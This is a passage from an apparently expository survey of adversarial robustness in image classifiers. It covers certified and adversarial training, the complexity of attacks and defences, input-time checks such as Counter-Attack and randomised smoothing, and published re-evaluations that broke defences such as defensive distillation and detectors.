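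The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors. The record network used a little over 10²¹, about a billion times fewer.

Some of the remaining errors arise because the perturbation ball includes images that no longer show the original object. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best network misclassified. Their average accuracy on the whole test set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, if we assume that people would classify all the other images correctly. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding those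 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. With only three participants, all from the research team, the study gives a rough estimate, but it suggests that local robustness at 8/255 sometimes requires the wrong label.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same architecture. Where it could match the architectures directly, the robust networks' accuracy on unaltered images was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower.

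### Certified training turns the problem into one in NP

Let g be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. Let U(θ) be an upper bound on g over the whole ball, computed with intervals or a linear relaxation. Certified training asks whether

∃θ: θ is valid, and U(θ) < 0.

Certified training replaces the "for all" condition on perturbations with a computed bound. If parameters have limited length, θ is then a certificate for a yes answer, because a checker can run the validity test and compute the bound in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in NP. It is also NP-hard, because a validity test may accept only the satisfying assignments of a 3SAT formula. In terms of complexity classes, certified training is no harder than attacking.

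The bound doesn't have to be simple. The certificate can contain θ and a proof of robustness, such as the list of cases that branch and bound has closed. The problem stays in NP as long as the proof has polynomial length and a checker can verify it in polynomial time.

Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time bound fails to certify some robust networks, because a bound that certified them all would put certification in P, which would imply P = NP. The certified problem excludes these networks, so its answer can be no when the answer to the original problem is yes.

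For example, the two-pixel classifier outputs "edge" when ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) exceeds t, and the only valid thresholds are 0 ≤ t < 1. At the input (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.3, the pixels can differ by at most 0.8, so every valid t of at least 0.8 is robust. But x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.4 to 0.8, so interval bounds allow the sum of the two ReLUs to reach 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. No valid threshold is that high, so certified training with intervals fails. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of exactly 0.8, so certified training with it succeeds.

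If the biases are free as well, intervals are enough. Change the two ReLUs to

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.8) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.8),

and set t = 0.1. Interval bounds now show that both ReLUs output 0 on the whole ball, so every input there gets the label "flat". At (1, 0) the first ReLU outputs 0.2, so the network still answers "edge", as the validity constraint requires. Certified training relies on this freedom: instead of improving the bound for a given network, it looks for a network that suits the bound.

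### Interval training and its successors

Interval training, which Gowal and colleagues developed in 2018, carries a box through the network during every training step. If a box has centre c and half-width r in each coordinate, a layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

Wc + b and |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then applies to the two ends of each interval. The cost is similar to running the network twice. At the end, training computes the cross-entropy as if the correct label had its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. This is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, and gradient descent can lower it like any other loss.

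The boxes tend to grow from layer to layer, so training pushes the network towards weights that keep them small. This makes the network easy to certify, but it also limits what the network learns. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training with linear relaxations has consistently done worse than training with intervals, despite the tighter bounds. It cites the explanation that the tighter bounds change less smoothly with the weights, which makes optimisation harder.

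The successors of interval training loosen the demands on the network during training and leave the proof to a complete verifier afterwards:

- SABR computes interval bounds only on a smaller box around an adversarial example found by PGD.
- TAPS applies intervals to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest.
- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α) times the loss under PGD plus α times the interval loss.
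- CC-DIST also trains the network to copy the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher" network.
- AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the network to reproduce on attacked images the probabilities that a teacher gives to the clean ones, and adds α times the interval loss.

The weight α is often small, ranging from 0.0005 to 0.05 in one series of experiments with AD-CERT. As Melis and colleagues lowered α, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but it fell sharply once α dropped below a certain point, because the network became too hard for the verifier.

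Of these losses, only the one used in plain interval training is a true upper bound on the worst loss, so a low value of any of the others does not prove that a network is robust. The certified accuracies in the next table come from verifying the trained networks, using α,β-CROWN in the case of AD-CERT. All the figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
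|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet (no ReLUs) | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the newer methods certify about nine percentage points more images than interval training. At 8/255, all later work has raised the certified accuracy of ReLU networks by little more than half a point, although clean accuracy has improved by several points. The best certified result at 8/255 comes from SortNet, whose architecture guarantees that no score can change by more than the largest change to a pixel, so a large enough lead for the winning label proves that the prediction is robust.

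Comparing these figures directly with the 73.71% on RobustBench would be unfair, because the certified networks have seven layers and train on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while the RobustBench leader is far larger and uses hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The teachers in Melis and colleagues are a better comparison because they have the same architecture as the certified networks.

| Network | ε | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
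|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros are estimates, because α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues stopped there. Many of the teachers' answers may well be robust, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time. For the certified networks, the verifier proves robustness for almost every image on which AutoAttack fails. At 8/255, these networks have about 20 points lower clean accuracy than the teachers and 5 points lower accuracy under attack.

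### What certifiable networks can compute

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function on a bounded region and any desired accuracy, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function to that accuracy and whose interval bounds are nearly exact on every box. So the lower accuracy of networks certified with interval bounds can't be explained simply by saying that no accurate network has tight bounds.

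For a finite training set, one can write down a certifiable network directly by adapting the construction of Yu and colleagues for robust memorization. As before, λ is the separation between inputs with different labels, and the radius μ is less than λ/2. Let

Dᵢ(x) = Σⱼ [ReLU(xᵢⱼ − xⱼ − μ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ − μ)],

where j runs over the coordinates. The score for a label is the sum of

ReLU(1 − Dᵢ(x)/(λ − 2μ))

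over all training inputs xᵢ with that label. On the ball around xᵢ, interval bounds show that Dᵢ is 0, so the correct label scores at least 1. For every training input xₖ with a different label, some coordinate differs from that of xᵢ by at least λ, so Dₖ is at least λ − 2μ and its term is 0. Every wrong label therefore scores 0, and intervals certify every ball.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this network has about 307 million ReLUs in two hidden layers. It would be nearly useless on new images, but it shows that the training data alone do not make interval certification impossible. The obstacle must involve network size, the training method or accuracy on new inputs.

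Intervals do have limits when one network has to work for many radii. Let the inputs −2 and 2 have one label and 0 the other. The function |x| − 1 separates them, and it is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, it has an interval bound of 2r − 1 on the ball of radius r around 0, so intervals certify it only for r below ½. For any particular r below 1, the network

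ReLU(x − r) + ReLU(−x − r)

with the threshold 1 − r works, but intervals stop certifying it at the radius (1 + r)/2, which is still below 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that no design avoids this. For any network that classifies three such points, there is a valid robustness requirement that interval bounds cannot prove. They also showed that for any fixed radius below half the separation, networks with one hidden layer fail on some larger sets of points. The memorising network above needs its second hidden layer.

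More precise relaxations have a similar limit. For inputs between 0 and 1, a network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which bounds the output by (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. In 2024 Baader, Müller, Mao and Vechev showed that no ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂) and have exact bounds on every box, even with the best relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. For functions of a single input, tighter relaxations do allow networks to compute more functions with exact bounds than interval analysis does.

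*Multi-neuron relaxations* constrain several ReLUs together and so capture some of the dependence between them. Mao, Zhang and Vechev showed in 2025 that these are incomplete too, even if they describe any fixed number of neurons and layers as precisely as a convex set allows. They also showed that multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds if one either adds a polynomial number of ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged or splits the input region into convex pieces. Adding ReLUs this way can't make single-neuron relaxations exact. Since exact bounds would solve the certification problem, computing them must still take more than polynomial time in the worst case, unless P = NP.

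Even where a certifiably robust network exists, finding it can be hard, including for someone who already has a robust network. An algorithm that could quickly rebuild any ReLU network so that its interval bounds came within ¼ of the original's true range could also be used to solve 3SAT quickly. Wurm's clause-counting network has a maximum of m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it isn't, and the rebuilt network's interval bound would be accurate enough to tell which. Wang, Albarghouthi, Prakriya and Jha (2022) proved the stronger result that approximating a network's range, which such an algorithm would have to do, is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems unless NP = coNP.

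These theorems probably don't explain most of the accuracy lost in certified training. Three of them concern exact bounds or one network for every radius, while a classifier only needs bounds precise enough to show that the correct label scores highest at one ε. The experiments suggest that optimisation matters at least as much, since tighter relaxations can certify more networks but have given worse results when used in training.

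### Choosing a method

For a network with few inputs and a precise safety requirement, such as a small controller, the counterexample-guided loop is a reasonable first choice. It puts no restriction on the network beyond the requirement, and if it terminates, it has proved that the network meets it. The loop should search for counterexamples with an attack first and run the verifier only when the attack fails. If the verifier starts to time out, the engineer can add certified training to the loop. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes a version that divides the input region into boxes, trains on the verifier's bound for each box, and splits the boxes during training. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds and make counterexamples easier to find.

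For image classifiers that don't need a proof of robustness, adversarial training gives the best accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. The attack used in training should take several steps, and the final test should use different and stronger attacks. One of the fast methods in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had 51.31% accuracy against 50-step PGD with a perturbation size of 8/255, but only 42.43% against AutoAttack.

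An engineer who needs a proof of robustness must plan for it before training, because verifiers can prove little about an adversarially trained network of even moderate size. The resulting loss of accuracy depends mainly on ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best certified ReLU network is about 9 points less accurate on clean images than its teacher, which may be acceptable in a safety-critical system. At 8/255, the best certified ReLU network misclassifies almost half of the clean images, so few applications could use it.

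## Checking robustness when the input arrives

A defender can avoid searching for robust parameters by leaving the network as it is, testing each input as it arrives, and refusing to answer if the network isn't locally robust around it. Marro and Lombardi propose such a system, called Counter-Attack, as a proof of concept. Their theorems show that fooling it can be harder than running it, but it leaves some inputs unanswered.

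### Counter-Attack

Counter-Attack wraps an existing classifier f and has one setting, the radius ε. For each incoming input x, which an attacker may already have altered, it does the following:

1. Compute the label f(x).
2. Run an exact attack on x, meaning one that finds an adversarial example within distance ε whenever one exists.
3. If there is none, output f(x).
4. If there is one, output a flag instead of a label. A person or a slower and more reliable model then handles the input, or the system rejects it.

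The two-pixel classifier outputs "edge" if the pixels differ by more than 0.5. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes the input (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1.

| Altered input | Size of the change | Label from f | Pixel differences within 0.1 | Counter-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | flat | 0 to 0.4 | flat |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1 | flat | 0.2 to 0.6 | flag |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.2 | edge | 0.4 to 0.8 | flag |
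| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.3 | edge | 0.6 to 1 | edge |

Counter-Attack is guaranteed to flag any attack of radius at most ε that changes the label. Suppose an attacker changes x into a point x′ within distance ε, and f(x′) ≠ f(x). Distance is symmetric, so x lies in the ε-ball around x′ and is an adversarial example for x′. The exact attack on x′ therefore succeeds, and Counter-Attack flags x′.

Marro and Lombardi's Theorem 4.1 is printed with its inequality reversed. It is stated for attacks of radius "greater than or equal to ε", but the proof covers radii up to ε, and the last row of the table is a counterexample to the printed statement. A corollary about other norms contains the same error. The corrected corollary implies that an L∞ check at radius ε also stops Euclidean perturbations of length up to ε, while a Euclidean check at radius ε for a network with n inputs stops L∞ perturbations only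 up to ε/√n, which is ε/28 for a 784-pixel image.

The protection is stronger if Counter-Attack answers the original input. Suppose it gives different labels to two inputs, x and x′, that are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so it would need to have both labels, which is impossible. An attacker who starts from an answered input must therefore move it by more than 2ε (0.25 in the example) to make Counter-Attack return a different label.

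### Fooling it from further away

An attacker with a larger radius ε′ > ε has to find an input that f labels differently and that is itself locally robust:

∃x′ ∈ B(x, ε′): f(x′) ≠ f(x), and ∀x″ ∈ B(x′, ε): f(x″) = f(x′).

Deciding whether such an x′ exists has the same "there is, for all" form as robust training, with the altered input in place of the parameters. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete (Theorem 4.3).

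The hardness proof again starts from the ∃∀ version of 3SAT. Call the two groups of variables u and y. The question is whether some assignment to u makes the formula R(u, y) false for every y. The network has one input coordinate for each pair of variables, and its value encodes both:

| Value of the coordinate | u | y |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and ¼ | false | false |
| between ¼ and ½ | false | true |
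| between ½ and ¾ | true | false |
| between ¾ and 1 | true | true |

The attack starts at (½, …, ½) with ε′ = ½, and Counter-Attack checks a radius between ¼ and ½, say 0.3. The network gives label 1 to any input that has a coordinate of exactly ½. Any other input gets label 0 if one of its coordinates lies on a border or outside the table. All remaining inputs get label 1 if R is true and label 0 if it is false.

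The starting point has label 1, so the attacker needs a ball of radius 0.3 that contains only label 0. No coordinate of its centre can be within 0.3 of ½, because the ball would then contain a point with label 1. The attacker must therefore put each coordinate near 0, which makes u false, or near 1, which makes u true. Around 0, the ball reaches from −0.3 to 0.3. It includes values for y false and for y true, but none for u true. The ball thus fixes u and runs through every assignment to y, and the attack succeeds exactly when R is false for all of them. (One formula in the proof prints the inner radius as ¼. A ball of that size around 0 would miss the values for y true.)

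With one coordinate and R = (u or y) and (u or not y), the attacker succeeds at 0 because R is false whenever u is false. With one coordinate and R = (u or y), no attack exists. The ball around 0 contains 0.28, where y is true and the label is 1, and the ball around 1 also contains a point with label 1.

Whenever the attack in this proof succeeds, Counter-Attack would also have flagged the starting input, because the point halfway to x′ is at most ¼ from the start and has a different label. Marro and Lombardi don't mention this limitation. As proved, the theorem covers attacks that turn a flagged input into a wrong answer. It also holds for answered inputs after a small change to the network that Marro and Lombardi use for other norms. With that network, Counter-Attack checks a radius between ⅛ and ¼, and the attacker can encode u with the values ¼ and ¾. The change is to add an input w that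 starts at 0 and to give label 1 to every point with w ≤ ¼. Counter-Attack then answers the starting input, while an attacker with radius ½ can set w to ½ and face the original problem.

Running the Counter-Attack defence is NP-hard and attacking it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which Marro and Lombardi describe as a reversed asymmetry. But an ordinary network already has a one-level gap between running and attacking, and Counter-Attack only moves both tasks up one level. Their general bound on slow classifiers implies that no design can have a larger gap.

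### Exact, heuristic and approximate checks

The guarantee needs an exact attack, which in practice means a complete verifier. Replacing it with something faster keeps only part of the guarantee.

| Check | If Counter-Attack answers | If Counter-Attack flags |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | f is locally robust there | f is not locally robust there |
| Heuristic attack, such as PGD | no guarantee | f is not locally robust there |
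| Lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example | f is locally robust there | f may or may not be robust |

Only the exact attack and the lower bound stop every attack within ε. A sensible way to combine the methods is to run the heuristic attack first, flag the input if the attack succeeds, and otherwise answer only if the lower bound exceeds ε.

Marro and Lombardi also suggest using heuristic attacks alone and correcting for their error, since on small networks the attacks overestimated the true distance by only a few percent. But they measured that error on ordinary test images. An attacker who knows which heuristic the system runs can look for inputs on which it fails, and the average error on test images is a poor guide to the error on those inputs.

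### What the flags cost

Counter-Attack returns a label for exactly the inputs on which f is already locally robust, so it doesn't make f robust on any others. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has zero robust accuracy at 8/255, so Counter-Attack with that radius would flag every image the network classifies correctly. Even with the best network on the leaderboard, it would flag at least about a fifth of all images even though the network classifies them correctly. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend the method as a complement to robust training.

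An attacker can also make the system flag inputs that it would normally answer. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance d, moving the input towards it by d − ε is enough. In the two-pixel example, d is just over 0.15, and changing each pixel by 0.06 gives (0.66, 0.34), which Counter-Attack flags. This matters if a person has to review each flagged input, or if a vehicle has to act on the answer.

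Counter-Attack can guarantee an answer everywhere in a ball of radius ε only if the network is locally robust at radius 2ε. Finding parameters that achieve this is the same robust training problem with a larger ball. Counter-Attack therefore avoids the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem only for defenders who can tolerate attackers forcing it to flag inputs.

The check also has to run on every query. On an adversarially trained network like the teachers of Melis and colleagues, a system that flagged every input on which the verifier timed out would be safe but would answer almost nothing. Certified training makes the check practical. With the AD-CERT network for radius 2/255, only about 14% of images would be labelled correctly but still flagged.

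### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that, ignoring running time, rejecting altered inputs is easier than classifying them correctly by only a factor of two in the radius. Call a detector robust on x at radius ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within distance ε of x. Under this definition, the detector still succeeds if an attacker alters x to force a rejection, but it fails if it rejects x itself.

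Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects:

1. Run the detector on the incoming input x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. Otherwise, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector doesn't reject, and output its label.

Suppose x̂ is at most ε/2 from the clean input x. The search in step 2 always finds a point, because x itself qualifies. Any point it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and the detector correctly labels every input there that it doesn't reject. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

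Conversely, Counter-Attack with radius ε/2 turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The proof is the midpoint argument above. Converting a classifier into a detector and back restores the original radius, so neither conversion adds robustness beyond what training provided.

Converting a detector into a classifier requires a search that can be intractable for neural networks, so Tramèr uses the conversion mainly to judge whether published claims are plausible. A claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than the state of the art. One detector was reported to have at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Euclidean perturbations of length 2.9, while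 the best classifier at half that length reached 30%.

This check assumes that unlimited computation at test time wouldn't by itself produce a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr argues that training data is more likely to be the bottleneck, but calls the question open. A claim can also pass the check and still be false. In 2019, Roth and colleagues claimed 66% at 8/255 for their detector, which is below the 79% that the reduction allows, but other researchers broke the detector the same year.

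Certified defences, whose robustness claims are proved, closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The figures were 33% for classifiers at 8/255 and 32% for detectors at 16/255.

### Defences that change the input or the network

Many defences do extra computation on each input but still give every input a label. Some try to remove the perturbation before classifying, and others adjust the network's internal values. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine such defences with attacks designed for each one. The table shows five, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same network without the defence.

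| What the defence does to the input | Running time | Claimed | Measured | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers confidence in every label at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Restores the natural structure of images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Minimises a self-supervised loss | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
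| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

None of the nine defenses improved significantly on a good network with fixed parameters, and four made an already robust network worse. The generative model added 33.7 points to an undefended network, but adversarial training achieves more with a fraction of the computation at run time.

The defence in the first row is the most similar to Counter-Attack because it runs 20 steps of PGD on the incoming image. It assumes that perturbations change a wrong label more easily than a correct one. Its designers had tested it mainly with perturbations made for the undefended network. Croce and colleagues attacked the network and defence together, using a five-step version of the defence to compute gradients and averaging over its random starting points.

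The second defence can't help even in principle, because pushing an image towards the label the network already gives it doesn't move the decision boundary. It only makes the gradients less useful to an attacker. Under an attack that uses only the final label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Croce and colleagues reduced both figures to 63.7% by reusing perturbations from the undefended network.

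### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a method that gives a guarantee of robustness at test time without an NP-hard computation. The method replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To label x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and outputs the most common label.

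Suppose f gives the label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p > ½. Then g gives the label A to every input within Euclidean distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof shows that, among all classifiers that label noisy copies of x as A with probability p, a shift δ does the most damage to one whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. After the shift, this classifier outputs A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < R. The proof covers every f, so it applies to networks of any size and architecture.

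Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. If all 1,000 noisy copies get label A, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 2.46σ. The certificate can be wrong, with a probability that the user chooses. If the vote is too close, the method abstains.

Smoothing doesn't contradict the coNP-completeness of certification, because it certifies the robustness of g, not f. It is also incomplete, since g may be robust well beyond R. In the terms of the table above, smoothing provides a lower bound that holds with high probability. Flagging every input whose certified radius is below ε therefore gives a polynomial-time version of Counter-Attack.

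In 2019, the defence of Cohen and colleagues was the only certified one that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. It certified 49% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. These radii cover only small changes in the L∞ norm, because converting a Euclidean radius to an L∞ radius means dividing by the square root of the number of coordinates. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers L∞ changes of up to about a third of one brightness step.

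Smoothing also allows a practical test of how hard it is for larger changes to fool a system that checks each input. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for images that a smoothed classifier both mislabels and certifies. They used gradient descent to find a change that gave 400 noisy copies of an image the same wrong label, with penalties to keep the change smooth and free of obvious colour shifts. The changes were larger than the certified radius but still hard to notice, and one led the classifier to label a black swan as a "hook".

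The less restricted version of the attack always succeeded on the images for which the classifier didn't abstain. On CIFAR-10 the altered images had larger certified radii than natural ones, averaging 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet their radii were about the same at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30) and smaller at higher levels. The certificates were all technically correct, since each altered image was surrounded by images with the same wrong label. Finding such an image is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the worst case for Counter-Attack, but 300 steps of gradient descent were enough here.

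Certificates can help attackers in another way, by telling them that a successful perturbation must be at least as large as the certified radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses this information and finds the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks.

### Relying on the attacker's limited computation

Cryptography protects messages from attackers with limited computing power, even where an unlimited attacker could break the code. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, build a classifier with the same property. They start from any classifier h that has adversarial examples and add a digital signature to each input:

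1. Whoever produces an input x generates a private signing key and a public verification key, and signs x. The complete input consists of x, the signature and the verification key, which is stored in an error-correcting code.
2. The classifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the output is h(x). Otherwise the classifier rejects the input.

An attacker who changes x needs a new valid signature, and forging one is infeasible in polynomial time under standard assumptions. The error-correcting code ensures that replacing the verification key with the attacker's own would require changing more bits than the budget allows. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature by trying them all, and because signatures are short, the forged input stays close to the original.

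This is a stronger kind of protection than Theorem 4.3 gives, because Σ₂ᵖ-completeness means that some instances are hard, whereas a secure signature scheme makes forgery fail on nearly every input. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If a classifier resists efficient attackers noticeably better than unlimited ones, and its inputs can be sampled efficiently, then an efficient algorithm can generate satisfiable formulas that no efficient algorithm can solve except with negligible probability. Generating such formulas requires more than P ≠ NP, which guarantees only that hard formulas exist.

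The method's robustness comes entirely from the signature, and the underlying classifier h is as fragile as before. The method helps only if someone trustworthy signs each image before an attacker can alter it, so it can't stop an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign before the camera photographs it. Garg and colleagues also construct a classifier that never rejects, but only for an artificial task in which the label depends on whether the signature is valid. They leave open whether natural problems such as image recognition allow anything similar.

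More recently, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that computation at test time can achieve something that training can't, for one artificial task and under several cryptographic assumptions. Each question in the task records ℓ steps of a long computation that nobody can shortcut, and a correct answer must continue it for at least √ℓ more steps. An attacker who holds a fixed model can feed the model's answers back to it as new questions until they reach a point that its training never covered. Encryption hides from the model how many steps a question records.

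A defender who computes after the input arrives carries out the next steps of the computation. If training takes S operations, about √S more per input are enough to withstand attackers that use on the order of S operations. Every fixed model trained with S operations fails against much weaker attackers, as long as running the model takes far fewer than √S operations.

The proof depends on the task allowing many correct answers to each question. Gluch and colleagues don't know whether any classification task behaves the same way. For classification, they prove instead that if one side has roughly the square of the other's resources, either a single attack fools every weaker defender or a fixed model withstands every weaker attacker. Their attackers may submit any input, so neither theorem directly concerns perturbation balls.

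## Which defences were broken, and how

Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between attacking and training is one reason attackers keep defeating new defences. The defeats they cite come mostly from re-evaluations, in which researchers attack a published defence for image classifiers again and compare the result with the original claim. Such work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective by early 2025, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

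### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues presented in 2016, trains two networks of the same design. During training, each network divides its scores by a constant, such as 100, before turning them into probabilities. The first network's probabilities serve as training labels for the second, which then classifies inputs without the division. The designers reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel added that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack.

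In the same month, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation by slightly modifying a standard attack (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). On handwritten digits, the attack produced a wrong label they had chosen for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

They explained why the earlier attacks had failed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). A network whose scores are divided by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Without the division, scores this large make the gradient round to 0. An attack that works with the scores instead of the probabilities avoids this, and their three new attacks succeeded on every image. The average Euclidean change they needed on MNIST was 2.2,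 only a little more than the 1.76 for an undefended network. (One puzzle remained. The fast gradient sign method still failed after they had scaled the scores back down, and they couldn't explain why.)

### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, first with a strong attack on the classifier alone and then with attacks designed to fool the detector as well.

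Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. One detector, a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors. For some, they fooled the classifier and detector together by treating them as a single network with an extra label, "adversarial", and searching for an input that the network would give a wrong label other than "adversarial". Other detectors required different attacks. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table shows the average Euclidean distance the attacker had to move an image.

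| What the detector uses | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" label | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A second network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A second network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How typical the last hidden layer's values are | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when random neurons are switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

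Another detector worked on MNIST because of the black border around the images. The standard attacks left faint grey marks on the border, and the detector in effect responded to those marks. It did not distinguish altered images from ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

The detector that switches off random neurons held up best. The single-network attack failed against it, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that their objective varied too much in size for gradient descent to work well, and with a better objective the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The first attempt alone would have made the defence look fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner still regard the defence as the only one of the ten that they didn't break completely, because evading it on CIFAR-10 required a change about five times larger, though still too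 small to see.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine were presented as robust against an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a proof. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that their design deprived gradient attacks of a useful direction to follow.

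The two-pixel classifier shows how this happens. Suppose a designer rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classification, hoping to remove small perturbations. A tiny change to the input (0.6, 0.4) then has no effect on the scores, so every slope is 0 and PGD never moves from there, however large ε is. But changing each pixel by 0.15 can give (0.75, 0.25), which rounds to (0.8, 0.2), where the pixels differ by 0.6 and the label is "edge". The rounding has made the classifier less robust at (0.6, 0.4), because the label can now change once ε exceeds 0.1 instead of 0.15.

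Athalye and colleagues keep such steps when they run the network but replace them with a smooth approximation when they compute slopes. In the example, one can ignore the rounding when computing slopes, which are then +1 and −1, as in the original classifier. With a step size of 0.05, the attack reaches (0.75, 0.25) on its third step.

When a defence is random, a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so attackers average gradients over many draws. One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had tested it with attacks fitted to a few fixed patterns, and dismissed an attack on the full range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

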